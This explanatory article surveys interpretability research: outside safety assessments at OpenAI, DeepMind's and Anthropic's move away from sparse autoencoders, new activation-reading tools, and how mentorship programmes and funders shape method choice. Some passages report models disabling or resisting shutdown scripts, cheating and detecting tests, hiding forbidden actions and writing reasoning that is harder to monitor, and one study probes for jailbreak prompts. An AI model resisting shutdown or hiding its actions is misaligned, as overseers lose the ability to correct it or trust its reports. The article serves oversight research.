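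**Access.** OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the task. These include source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Goodfire's researchers will use their own platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. This could include training dictionaries, although OpenAI's description doesn't commit Goodfire to any one method.

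This kind of access removes the barrier that kept outsiders from studying GPT-4's activations, but OpenAI controls how far it goes. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during their six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether they get it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the actual scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

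The time limit may be as serious a problem for dictionary producers as the narrow scope. Once its access ends, an outside team that trained an SAE on an OpenAI model can't train another with a different seed or on a different layer unless OpenAI renews that access.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, criticised the whole programme on related grounds. According to NPR, he thinks embedded auditing can achieve its aims only if auditors have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

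OpenAI can redact confidential information from assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings become public. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. It would be harder to justify for most research on dictionaries, and a finding may matter less once a newer model replaces the one it describes.

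Apollo Research negotiated some protection against misuse of these powers. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to report the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce can likewise report which requests for access OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

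A similar rule would affect Goodfire more than Transluce, because a model still in training is unreleased. Goodfire might find a useful latent during a training run and be unable to publish it until the model came out, if ever. Redaction could also prevent the release of a whole dictionary, because the decoder gives a clue to the model's size.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing and provides devices and office space. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's announcement also has sections on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

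Screening staff addresses individuals' conflicts of interest, but Goodfire's most obvious conflicts are at the company level. One of its investors, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, which has itself been a possible buyer of Goodfire. If Goodfire still hoped for a sale or a larger contract, it would have a reason to avoid embarrassing OpenAI. If it published something damaging, OpenAI could point to Anthropic's investment as a motive. Disclosing these ties would help readers judge the findings, but it would not remove either incentive. Goodfire reportedly refused the purchase, which is fairly good evidence that it values its independence, though the two companies could resume talks.

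Goodfire's ties don't seem to have confined it to one method. It helped replicate Anthropic's way of tracing computations, but it also studies individual neurons and ways of splitting up a model's weights. Its work at OpenAI could help a rival method by testing it on a frontier model, if the results become public. Readers can check Goodfire's findings about Kimi K2 by downloading the model and training another SAE for a few thousand dollars, but they won't be able to do the same for its findings about OpenAI's unreleased models.

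## When Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed their priorities

Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably did more than anyone else to make feature dictionaries a standard tool. Both still use them but have made them a lower priority. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in March 2025, after SAEs performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task. During 2026, Anthropic's team moved away from its long-term plan to break models down completely, to work on the safety problems of current models instead.

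### A test on harmful prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on SAEs, which it compared mainly by how well they rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so a better score didn't prove that an SAE was more useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore chose a task that matters outside interpretability, detecting harmful requests in user prompts. Some prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safety training.

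They compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It gives an activation x the score

s = w · x + b

and training on labelled examples sets the direction w and the constant b. A probe on an SAE uses the latents z instead of x, and the team let it use only a few of them. They expected this sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a rule built from a few meaningful concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

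The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks. Both sets had prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The team measured how often a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

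The SAEs had also lost relevant information. When the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE reconstructions, its score fell by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts but by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts.

The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the training data. One latent responded to question marks and was among the best at separating the two training datasets, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

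### How much did the test prove?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that sparse probes don't test whether an SAE has found a model's concepts. He thought even a perfect SAE might fail this test if a classifier that relies on a few sensible concepts doesn't generalise better than one that uses everything. Smith and colleagues had considered a similar possibility, that "harmful intent", as the people who labelled the data understood it, might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.

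Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain the result for reconstructions. The probe on reconstructions could use every latent and still did worse than a probe on the original activations.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision had never been based on this experiment alone. SAEs had failed at several other tasks, researchers kept finding flaws in them, and most of their successes seemed narrow or contrived. Smith and colleagues thought that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses for them should be easier to find.

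Not all of the other negative results are independent of DeepMind's. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple baselines could match SAEs at probing and at finding accidental patterns in a dataset. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote both this paper and the DeepMind report. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's two lead authors also did the work under Nanda in MATS, a research mentorship programme. Apollo Research provided more independent support by finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. Anthropic researchers, however, found that SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology.

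There is good evidence that SAEs are a poor choice for detecting a concept that researchers can already label, but much less evidence about how well they find concepts that nobody has thought of.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's team went further and gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a safety goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, and then finding a task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, with a few days of prompting, probing and steering before anything more elaborate.

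The team gave two main reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, including cheating and recognising when they were being tested. Ambitious interpretability had also progressed more slowly than the team had hoped. SAEs still left large errors, and larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed.

One of its examples was the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a direction from a single pair of prompts worked as well as SAE latents. Another involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the team needed no dictionary.

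Another research group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted shutdown after the same change to the prompt. Google DeepMind, though a leading producer of feature dictionaries, couldn't look inside its competitor's models because they are closed.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected explanations, but said simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. This helps explain why the team released Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after the statement, even though it had become less interested in designing better SAEs.

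### Objections to giving up the larger goal

The most common objection was that the new approach would discourage important science. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can reduce risk substantially. The DeepMind team accepts part of the criticism. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, and they want some of the field to continue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

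A different worry is that measurable tasks will push understanding aside. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when interpretability methods have to outscore simpler ones, researchers will keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. This is a real risk, and the DeepMind team also warns about overfitting to tasks. But a task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

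A prominent, long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thought the change had come far too late. The critic wrote in the same discussion that the approach had been "so dominant for years" and that its failure was foreseeable, and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around a few leading researchers. The critic gave no evidence for this explanation, and the hope of reading a model's thoughts would have attracted many people to the approach anyway. The critic had objected for years without much effect, while Google DeepMind's own disappointing results led it to change its plans within months.

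### Anthropic's turn to present-day safety

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models completely by splitting them into interpretable components. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team now focuses more on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and also studies how models think at other levels of detail.

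Reading a model's written reasoning may stop being a reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need to inspect activations directly. Google DeepMind's shutdown investigation worked because the model had written down what confused it, and such cases may become less common.

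Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey considers interpretability a natural way to find out.

These reasons are about urgency and would apply even if dictionaries worked very well. Anthropic's decision is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than Google DeepMind's, which followed a direct comparison.

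Some Anthropic researchers have also continued the older work. The May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* includes a study of which features can steer a model, and the June issue introduces a new kind of SAE that averages over a whole turn of conversation. In August, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still described the hope of reading a network like a computer program.

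Their paper also shows why that hope is difficult to fulfil. Superposition can give a model strong connections between unrelated features, so even with a perfect dictionary, researchers would still have to work out which connections matter. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a model with only one layer.

### Three newer tools

Anthropic has meanwhile introduced three tools that describe activations without an SAE. It announced the first, activation oracles, on 19 December 2025, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the team's posts. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about its own activations. For instance, a researcher could give it an activation and ask whether the model suspects it is being tested.

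A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the target model. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The text is much easier to read than a list of numbered latents, but it may not be true. The reward depends on how well the whole description works, so a description can earn a high reward even if one sentence is false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly argues that the first model can invent thoughts and that nobody can trace a phrase back to the part of the activation that caused it.

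The third tool, the Jacobian lens, is the simplest. It builds on an older method, the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the end. Write x_ℓ for the activation at layer ℓ, x_L for the final one, and U for the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Leaving out a normalisation step, the two methods are

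logit lens: U x_ℓ

Jacobian lens: U J_ℓ x_ℓ, where J_ℓ = average of ∂x_L / ∂x_ℓ

The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ typically changes the final activation. Researchers estimate it by averaging over many token positions. The words with the highest scores suggest what the model is representing at that layer, even if it never outputs those words.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. Some positions give very noisy derivatives, so the method sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each cluster and learns how to weight the matrices. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer.

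### What the tools cost

The earlier example, a 36-layer model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 entries per activation, gives a rough comparison. The memory figures assume full-precision training of every parameter with Adam and exclude intermediate results.

| Tool | What it requires | Numbers to fit | Training memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One direction, from labelled examples | 4,097 | Negligible | Score for one concept |
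| SAE with 65,536 latents | One dictionary at one site | 0.54 billion | 9 GB | Latents that still need labels |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix for each layer | 0.60 billion | No training; 1.2 GB to store | Words from the model's vocabulary |
| Activation oracle | One trained copy of the model | 8 billion | 128 GB | Answers to questions |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained copies of the model | 16 billion | 256 GB | Descriptions in sentences |

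A Jacobian lens for the whole model is therefore about the size of a single SAE, roughly a hundredth of the full suite described earlier, and it needs no labelling.

Fitting the lens also takes little compute. With 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and one backward pass through the model per passage for every entry of the final activation, it would take 8.4×10¹⁸ operations. That is less than five hours on an H100, at a cost of about $14. A J++ lens or a larger sample would cost more, but a small research group could still afford it.

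*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, found that monitoring a model with the lens adds almost no compute if the lens checks only a small list of words. By a simple calculation, scoring 1,000 words at all 36 layers adds about 2% to the compute for each token. Scoring a full vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would add almost three times as much compute as the model itself uses.

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are harder to make than SAEs, especially for large models. For Kimi K2, training an SAE with 65,536 latents takes about 15 gigabytes of memory. Training all the weights in two copies of the model would take 32 terabytes, or all the memory on 400 80-gigabyte chips. A team could avoid most of this memory use by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights. It would still have to run a trillion-parameter model throughout training, whereas it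 could train an SAE on saved activations after shutting the model down.

For closed models, access may matter more than memory. A company could give outsiders a file of activations without sharing the model, and they could train a probe or an SAE on it. They couldn't compute a Jacobian lens, because that needs derivatives from inside the model. They would have to train the model itself to make an oracle or a natural language autoencoder. An outside assessor with limited access to an unreleased model might therefore have to use one of the older methods, a probe or an SAE.

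Outsiders can use the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic has trained for open-weight models. Like users of Gemma Scope, they can study a model with a ready-made tool, but training another such tool with a different random seed or on different text would take far more resources.

### Did other researchers follow?

The Jacobian lens spread quickly. Neuronpedia used Anthropic's code to fit lenses for a range of models and shared them as *Jacobian Lens* under a permissive licence. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* planned to train a set for the models their team used, then learned that Neuronpedia had already done it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the lens to help choose neurons for safety work, though the research was part of an Anthropic programme.

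Other researchers also improved and challenged the lens. A LessWrong post proposed a better way to calculate the derivatives, and by October 2026 Ayonrinde and Lindsey had built that idea into the J++ lens. *J-Lens*, a report of a failed replication, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small OpenAI models. The logit lens, the older method, did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are old and tiny by current standards, so the Jacobian lens may still work well on larger ones. But people outside Anthropic could run the test, which outsiders could not do with the dictionaries for Claude or GPT-4.

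Researchers elsewhere have been much slower to leave SAEs. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope 14 months after Google DeepMind's negative results, and ByteDance trained its cross-layer transcoder six months after that. Many of the studies of whether dictionaries agree with one another also date from 2026. The delay is partly because large projects take time. Alibaba also wanted to show practical uses for its dictionaries, which is close to what Google DeepMind had asked SAE researchers to do.

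There is no good count of how many people changed direction. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda that year, said the whole field had hundreds of researchers, so the pragmatic group was probably a minority in late 2025. The review came out about two weeks after Google DeepMind's statement, so most of the people it counted must already have been working this way.

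### Lock-in or dependence?

Google DeepMind's decision is fairly strong evidence against lock-in at the company. The team had invested heavily in SAEs, yet it designed a test that SAEs could fail, published the result and told other researchers that the field had probably invested too much in them. An organisation that was sticking with SAEs because of its past spending would have had little reason to do this.

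However, the two labs' decisions are less independent than they look. In its statement, DeepMind's team thanks several Anthropic researchers for feedback, including Emmanuel Ameisen, Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey, who wrote Anthropic's update a year later. The statement's first example is also work by Lindsey's team. Such contact is normal in a small field, and the researchers may well agree because they have seen the same evidence. But their agreement should count for less than if the two teams had reached their conclusions separately.

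The argument that outside researchers depend on a lab is strongest where nobody else can make the dictionaries. Google DeepMind called on researchers in industry and academia to join its new approach, but they could keep making dictionaries, as Alibaba and ByteDance did. Others could also make the next suite for Gemma, but not for Claude. If Anthropic trains fewer dictionaries for its next models, outside researchers will have less evidence about those models, even if they still believe in the method.

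## How mentorship programmes and funders steer the choice of method

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic also influence the methods others use, because they train many of the field's newcomers. Much of this training happens in MATS, a programme in Berkeley and London that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced ones for about three months. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52% of that cohort's presentations included interpretability research, and the organisers planned to make interpretability less dominant.

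### How a stream works

MATS is organised into streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. Applicants first pass a general application and, for technical work, standard tests. They then apply to particular streams, whose mentors interview them, set them tasks and rank them. MATS matches applicants with mentors using both groups' rankings.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's application data. References from AI safety organisations predicted mentors' choices better than any other type of reference. Applicants already known in the field therefore have an advantage, which may make it harder for people with unfamiliar ideas to get in.

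*MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which MATS picks advisers, who pick mentors, who pick participants, who often pick their own projects. When choosing mentors for the winter 2023–24 round, the organisers also considered whether a research agenda could lead to a new paradigm and how supporting it would affect the wider field. With about 60 participants in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, they worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally steer the whole field.

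The programme has since grown quickly. The figures below come from the retrospective, MATS's account of summer 2024, and MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

| Cohort | Participants | Mentors | Participants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The average mentor now guides a much smaller share of each cohort. MATS has also added tracks in policy, security and biosecurity, so interpretability probably makes up much less than half of the programme.

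Each participant in the winter 2027 cohort will get a stipend of $19,200, free housing and $24,000 for computing. At the November price of $2.95 an hour, $24,000 buys about 8,100 hours on an H100. Training the 432 dictionaries in the earlier example, for an 8-billion-parameter model, takes about 6,600 hours. One participant could therefore pay to train a large suite, not counting the cost of harvesting, storage and labels.

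Participants are more limited by time than by computing power. Ten to twelve weeks is long enough to test an idea on a dictionary that someone else has made, but probably too short to invent a new decomposition and build the tools for it. The schedule therefore favours established methods even if no mentor insists on them. About 80% of recent applicants for a 6-to-12-month extension received one, so participants who do well in the first three months can take on longer projects.

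Mentors also help people find jobs. In a 2025 survey described in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 21 alumni said a reference from their mentor had helped them, while 32 said better research skills had. Alumni chose whether to respond, so the survey probably overrepresents successful ones. MATS reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three early participants said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic.

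### What Neel Nanda asked applicants to work on

Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and has supervised about 60 MATS participants. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* describes how he chose people in 2025. Applicants spent 12 to 20 hours on a research problem of their choice and sent him a report. About 32 of them then joined a five-week online programme that ended with a two-week project in pairs. Based largely on these projects, he picked about eight people for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, where he met each pair for an hour and a half a week.

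Applicants could choose any problem, but Nanda told them he would be more excited about applications that matched his interests, and gave them a long list of suggestions. His advice changed a good deal over time:

| Date | Nanda's view of SAEs | Projects he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | His main interest | Mostly SAE projects |
| February 2025 | Still interesting, but unlikely to solve the whole problem | Six topics, one of them SAEs |
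| August 2025 | Useful, but easy to waste effort on when a simpler method would do | Studies of how models behave, and practical uses of interpretability |
| Summer 2026 | No mention in the description of his stream | Safety problems, with whatever tool suits them |

Neel Nanda of MATS released a list of suggested projects in February, a month before his team published its negative results on SAEs. Many of the SAE projects on the list tested the method itself, such as whether SAEs find the right concepts or beat simple alternatives. Nanda also suggested trying parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights, on small language models. He dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, so newcomers heard about his doubts well after he began to have them.

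These lists probably influence more people than the eight Nanda accepts each time, because unsuccessful applicants read the same advice. The applications of the 32 finalists alone take hundreds of hours of unpaid work. Nanda also offers applicants a file of about 600,000 tokens to load into a language model as background. It contains tutorials, important papers and his own posts, so the answers newcomers get from an AI assistant may reflect his view of the field.

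Some of the advice also encourages people to rely on existing dictionaries, which is sensible for someone with two weeks to finish a project. Nanda tells beginners to learn how to use an SAE but not to worry about training one. One suggestion on the February list was to apply Llama Scope's dictionaries to a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 8B.

Nanda's former participants can pass on what they learned. Seven do interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two lead teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One of the seven, Arthur Conmy, leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind and has his own MATS stream, which tests interpretability methods on safety problems. He also interviews people from Nanda's two-week projects whom Nanda doesn't take, so they can still end up with a mentor Nanda trained.

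### Anthropic's programme

The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to a company's own research. Fellows choose a four-month project from ideas that Anthropic's mentors present, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide. More than 80% of the first cohort produced papers, and over 40% later joined Anthropic full time. The chance of a job gives fellows a good reason to pick a project the company cares about.

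Anthropic has a similar role in MATS's largest group of mentors, the "megastream". At the start of the programme, it runs a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects. Participants can also pitch their own. They then have about a week to try ideas before submitting their preferences. The researcher who pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor and makes the important decisions.

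One project from the Anthropic Fellows Program shows how a company's needs can shape a method. Anthropic's staff use SAEs to examine long transcripts, and an SAE gives them a separate list of active latents for every token. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson instead averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which gives one short list per turn. They tested this on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the results. Claude chose the new latents as the fuller description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten from these latents only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for an ordinary SAE.

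The new SAE makes auditing easier, but it still relies on the assumption that a sparse list of directions describes a model well. Shone and Dunlap, other participants in an Anthropic programme, worked on individual neurons instead, so not all of the company's mentors send newcomers to SAEs.

### What funders pay for

Funders can affect the choice of method without naming one. The number of people MATS can support depends on its budget, which, according to the retrospective, depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS could not afford everyone the mentors wanted, so its leaders divided the places according to how much they thought each mentor would gain from one more participant. An experienced mentor might get four places before a new one got any. A funder who admires a well-known SAE researcher could therefore increase the number of people working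 on SAEs just by giving to MATS.

The sums are large for a small field. Stipends and computing for 120 people cost about $5.2 million at the winter 2027 rates, excluding housing, offices and staff. MATS also added an autumn cohort in 2026, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, so it now runs three cohorts a year.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives a rough picture of who supports which kind of research:

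| Funder | Interpretability and related work it supports |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic funder | Sparse coding, steering with activations, monitoring concepts, lie detection, the geometry of representations, extracting hidden knowledge |
| Anthropic | Steering with activations, monitoring concepts, lie detection, extracting hidden knowledge, comparing models before and after training, pragmatic interpretability |
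| Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder | AI tools that explain other AIs, training models to describe their own workings |
| UK AI Security Institute | Lie detection |
| US National Science Foundation | Extracting hidden knowledge |

The review calls research on SAEs and related methods "sparse coding". Nearly every funder in the field supports it, including frontier companies, Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small groups. SAE research could therefore survive losing any one funder.

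Other ways of describing a network also have funders. The Astera Institute, a research foundation, supports work on the geometry of representations. Google DeepMind and Goodfire support causal abstraction, which checks whether a network carries out an algorithm that a researcher has written down. But the review lists funders without listing how much they gave to each kind of research, so a donor who paid for one paper looks the same as one that supports a team for years. Readers also can't tell from the list whether a funder asked for a particular method or accepted what researchers proposed.

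### How concentrated is the research?

The review also estimates how many full-time people work on each research agenda. For *Sparse Coding* the estimate is 50 to 100. The table shows all 14 of the review's interpretability agendas, with shares based on the middle of each range:

| Agenda | Full-time staff | Share of staff | Publications listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 23% | 33 |
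| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 11% | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 11% | 11 |
| Steering with activations | 20–100 | 9% | 15 |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | 30–60 | 7% | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 7% | 3 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 7% | 19 |
| Extracting hidden knowledge | 20–40 | 5% | 9 |
| How abilities develop during training | 10–50 | 5% | 14 |
| Lie detection | 10–50 | 5% | 11 |
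| Geometry of representations | 10–50 | 5% | 13 |
| Causal abstraction | 10–30 | 3% | 3 |
| Comparing models before and after training | 10–30 | 3% | 9 |
| Comparisons with human learning | 4 | 1% | 6 |

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the shares:

H = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is the share of agenda i. If everyone worked on one agenda, H would be 1. If people were spread evenly over all 14, it would be about 0.07. The estimates give H = 0.11, the same as for nine agendas of equal size (1/0.11 ≈ 9). By this measure, interpretability is quite diverse.

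The ranges are wide, so H could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.21, equivalent to between twelve and five equal agendas, and the share of people in sparse coding could be anywhere from 6% to 23%. The reviewers aren't specialists in most of these subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. One commenter found that the titles of three papers in another part of the review seemed to be invented. The totals are good enough to rule out a field in which almost everyone gives SAEs as their main subject, but not to detect a change of a few percentage points.

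A more serious problem is that the categories mix methods with goals. Someone who works on lie detection might use an SAE, a linear probe or neither. If half of the people outside sparse coding started from a public dictionary, about 56% of the field would depend on SAEs, but H would still be 0.11. Reverse engineering has the opposite problem, because it includes research on weights as well as on transcoders. Sparse coding also includes critics of SAEs. H therefore measures how people are spread over research topics, and the field could come to rely on one method without raising it. H also doesn't measure who produces the dictionaries.

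Sparse coding accounts for 44 of the 202 publications in the table, or 22%, about twice its share of the staff. Nanda co-wrote at least 12 of the 44, and Nora Belrose, a co-author of the experiment on SAEs with different random seeds, co-wrote another five. Two people therefore contributed to almost 40% of the listed work on SAEs, which is a much clearer sign of concentration than the index. A better index would count methods directly, recording which decomposition each paper uses, who trained it and who supervised the research.

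### Criticism from inside the programmes

Mentors' and funders' programmes produced some of the best-known papers that made SAEs look bad, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which came out of Nanda's MATS stream. This suggests that mentors and funders were not simply protecting SAEs.

Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann worked both on improving SAEs and on testing their limits. As MATS participants in summer 2024, they developed a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens but lets the number vary between tokens. On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations better than ordinary TopK. They also led the study that found SAEs don't provide a unique and complete list of units. Nanda and Lee Sharkey, another MATS mentor, were co-authors.

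Sharkey used to work on SAEs and now runs a stream built around a rival method, parameter decomposition. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he wants projects to draw at least on the ideas behind this method, which his team developed at Apollo Research and Goodfire. He doesn't assign topics, because he thinks people do better research when they care about the direction. He also tells applicants that his team isn't yet confident it has found the right way to describe a network.

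This is good evidence that the programmes don't enforce loyalty to one method, but weaker evidence that newcomers think independently of their mentors. Nanda was already losing confidence in ambitious interpretability when his participants wrote their critical papers, and Sharkey had a rival method to develop. A mentor who changes his mind can redirect a group of junior researchers. The new direction may be better, but its popularity still depends on a few people's judgement.

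Some criticism, including the seed experiment by Paulo and Belrose, came from people with no obvious tie to these mentors. This criticism matters more as a safeguard because it could have appeared even if Nanda and Sharkey had remained enthusiastic about SAEs.

### Good results or patronage?

SAEs may have become popular simply because their early results were good. Mentors, funders and newcomers could all have read the same papers and reached the same conclusion. Or newcomers may have used SAEs mainly because the people who could offer them money and jobs wanted them to. Under either explanation, a programme with SAE researchers as mentors would produce many papers about SAEs.

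The choices of companies outside these programmes support the first explanation. Alibaba and ByteDance had their own money and engineers, and still chose SAEs or closely related methods. They may have been following the best-known labs, but they had little need for a reference from a MATS mentor.

MATS also seems to bring additional people into alignment research, where they mostly join a mentor's agenda. When it asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they would probably have done otherwise, only 37% said alignment research, with or without a mentor. Others would have been taking classes or working at ordinary technology companies. The survey doesn't show whether participants would have chosen a different method if they had entered the field some other way.

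MATS could use its own records to test whether patronage affects the choice of method. In summer 2026 it put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. Comparing the weakest applicants admitted with the strongest who weren't would be almost like an experiment, because selection is partly luck. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. If patronage matters, those admitted should be more likely to use their mentor's method a few years later than those who narrowly missed out.

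Such a study wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose 50% of those admitted later use the method of the mentor they applied to, compared with 35% of those on the waiting list. With 120 people admitted and 63 on the waiting list, the difference of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 7.5, so one cohort would give only a borderline result. Two cohorts would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Studying interpretability alone would take more cohorts, since only some of the streams work on it. The study could also miss part of the effect, because people who don't get a place often find another programme, perhaps with mentors who hold similar views.

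The timing of researchers' move away from SAEs could also help distinguish Nanda's influence from the effect of the evidence. Google DeepMind published its negative results in March 2025, and everyone could read them. If the evidence alone drives the choice of method, people who had trained with Nanda should have moved away from SAEs at about the same rate as similar researchers who hadn't. A much faster change among his former participants would point to his personal influence. The two groups should also have similar goals, since Alibaba, for example, may have kept using SAEs to improve its products.

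The most useful data are in the proposals that funders rejected. Funders could check whether SAE projects won grants more often than projects on rival decompositions that received the same reviewer scores. Equal success rates wouldn't rule out funder influence, because researchers who expect a funder to prefer SAEs may never propose anything else. Asking applicants what they would study with unrestricted money, before they know which funder or mentor will read their answers, would reveal some of the projects they never proposed.

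## Parameter decomposition: a rival developed by a small group

Lee Sharkey's MATS stream works on parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun have taken the method from toy networks to a small language model, but SAEs have been applied to much larger models. Most of the published work on parameter decomposition still comes from Sharkey and his collaborators.

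### Splitting weights instead of activations

Think of all the weights in a network as one long list of numbers, θ. Parameter decomposition writes this list as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

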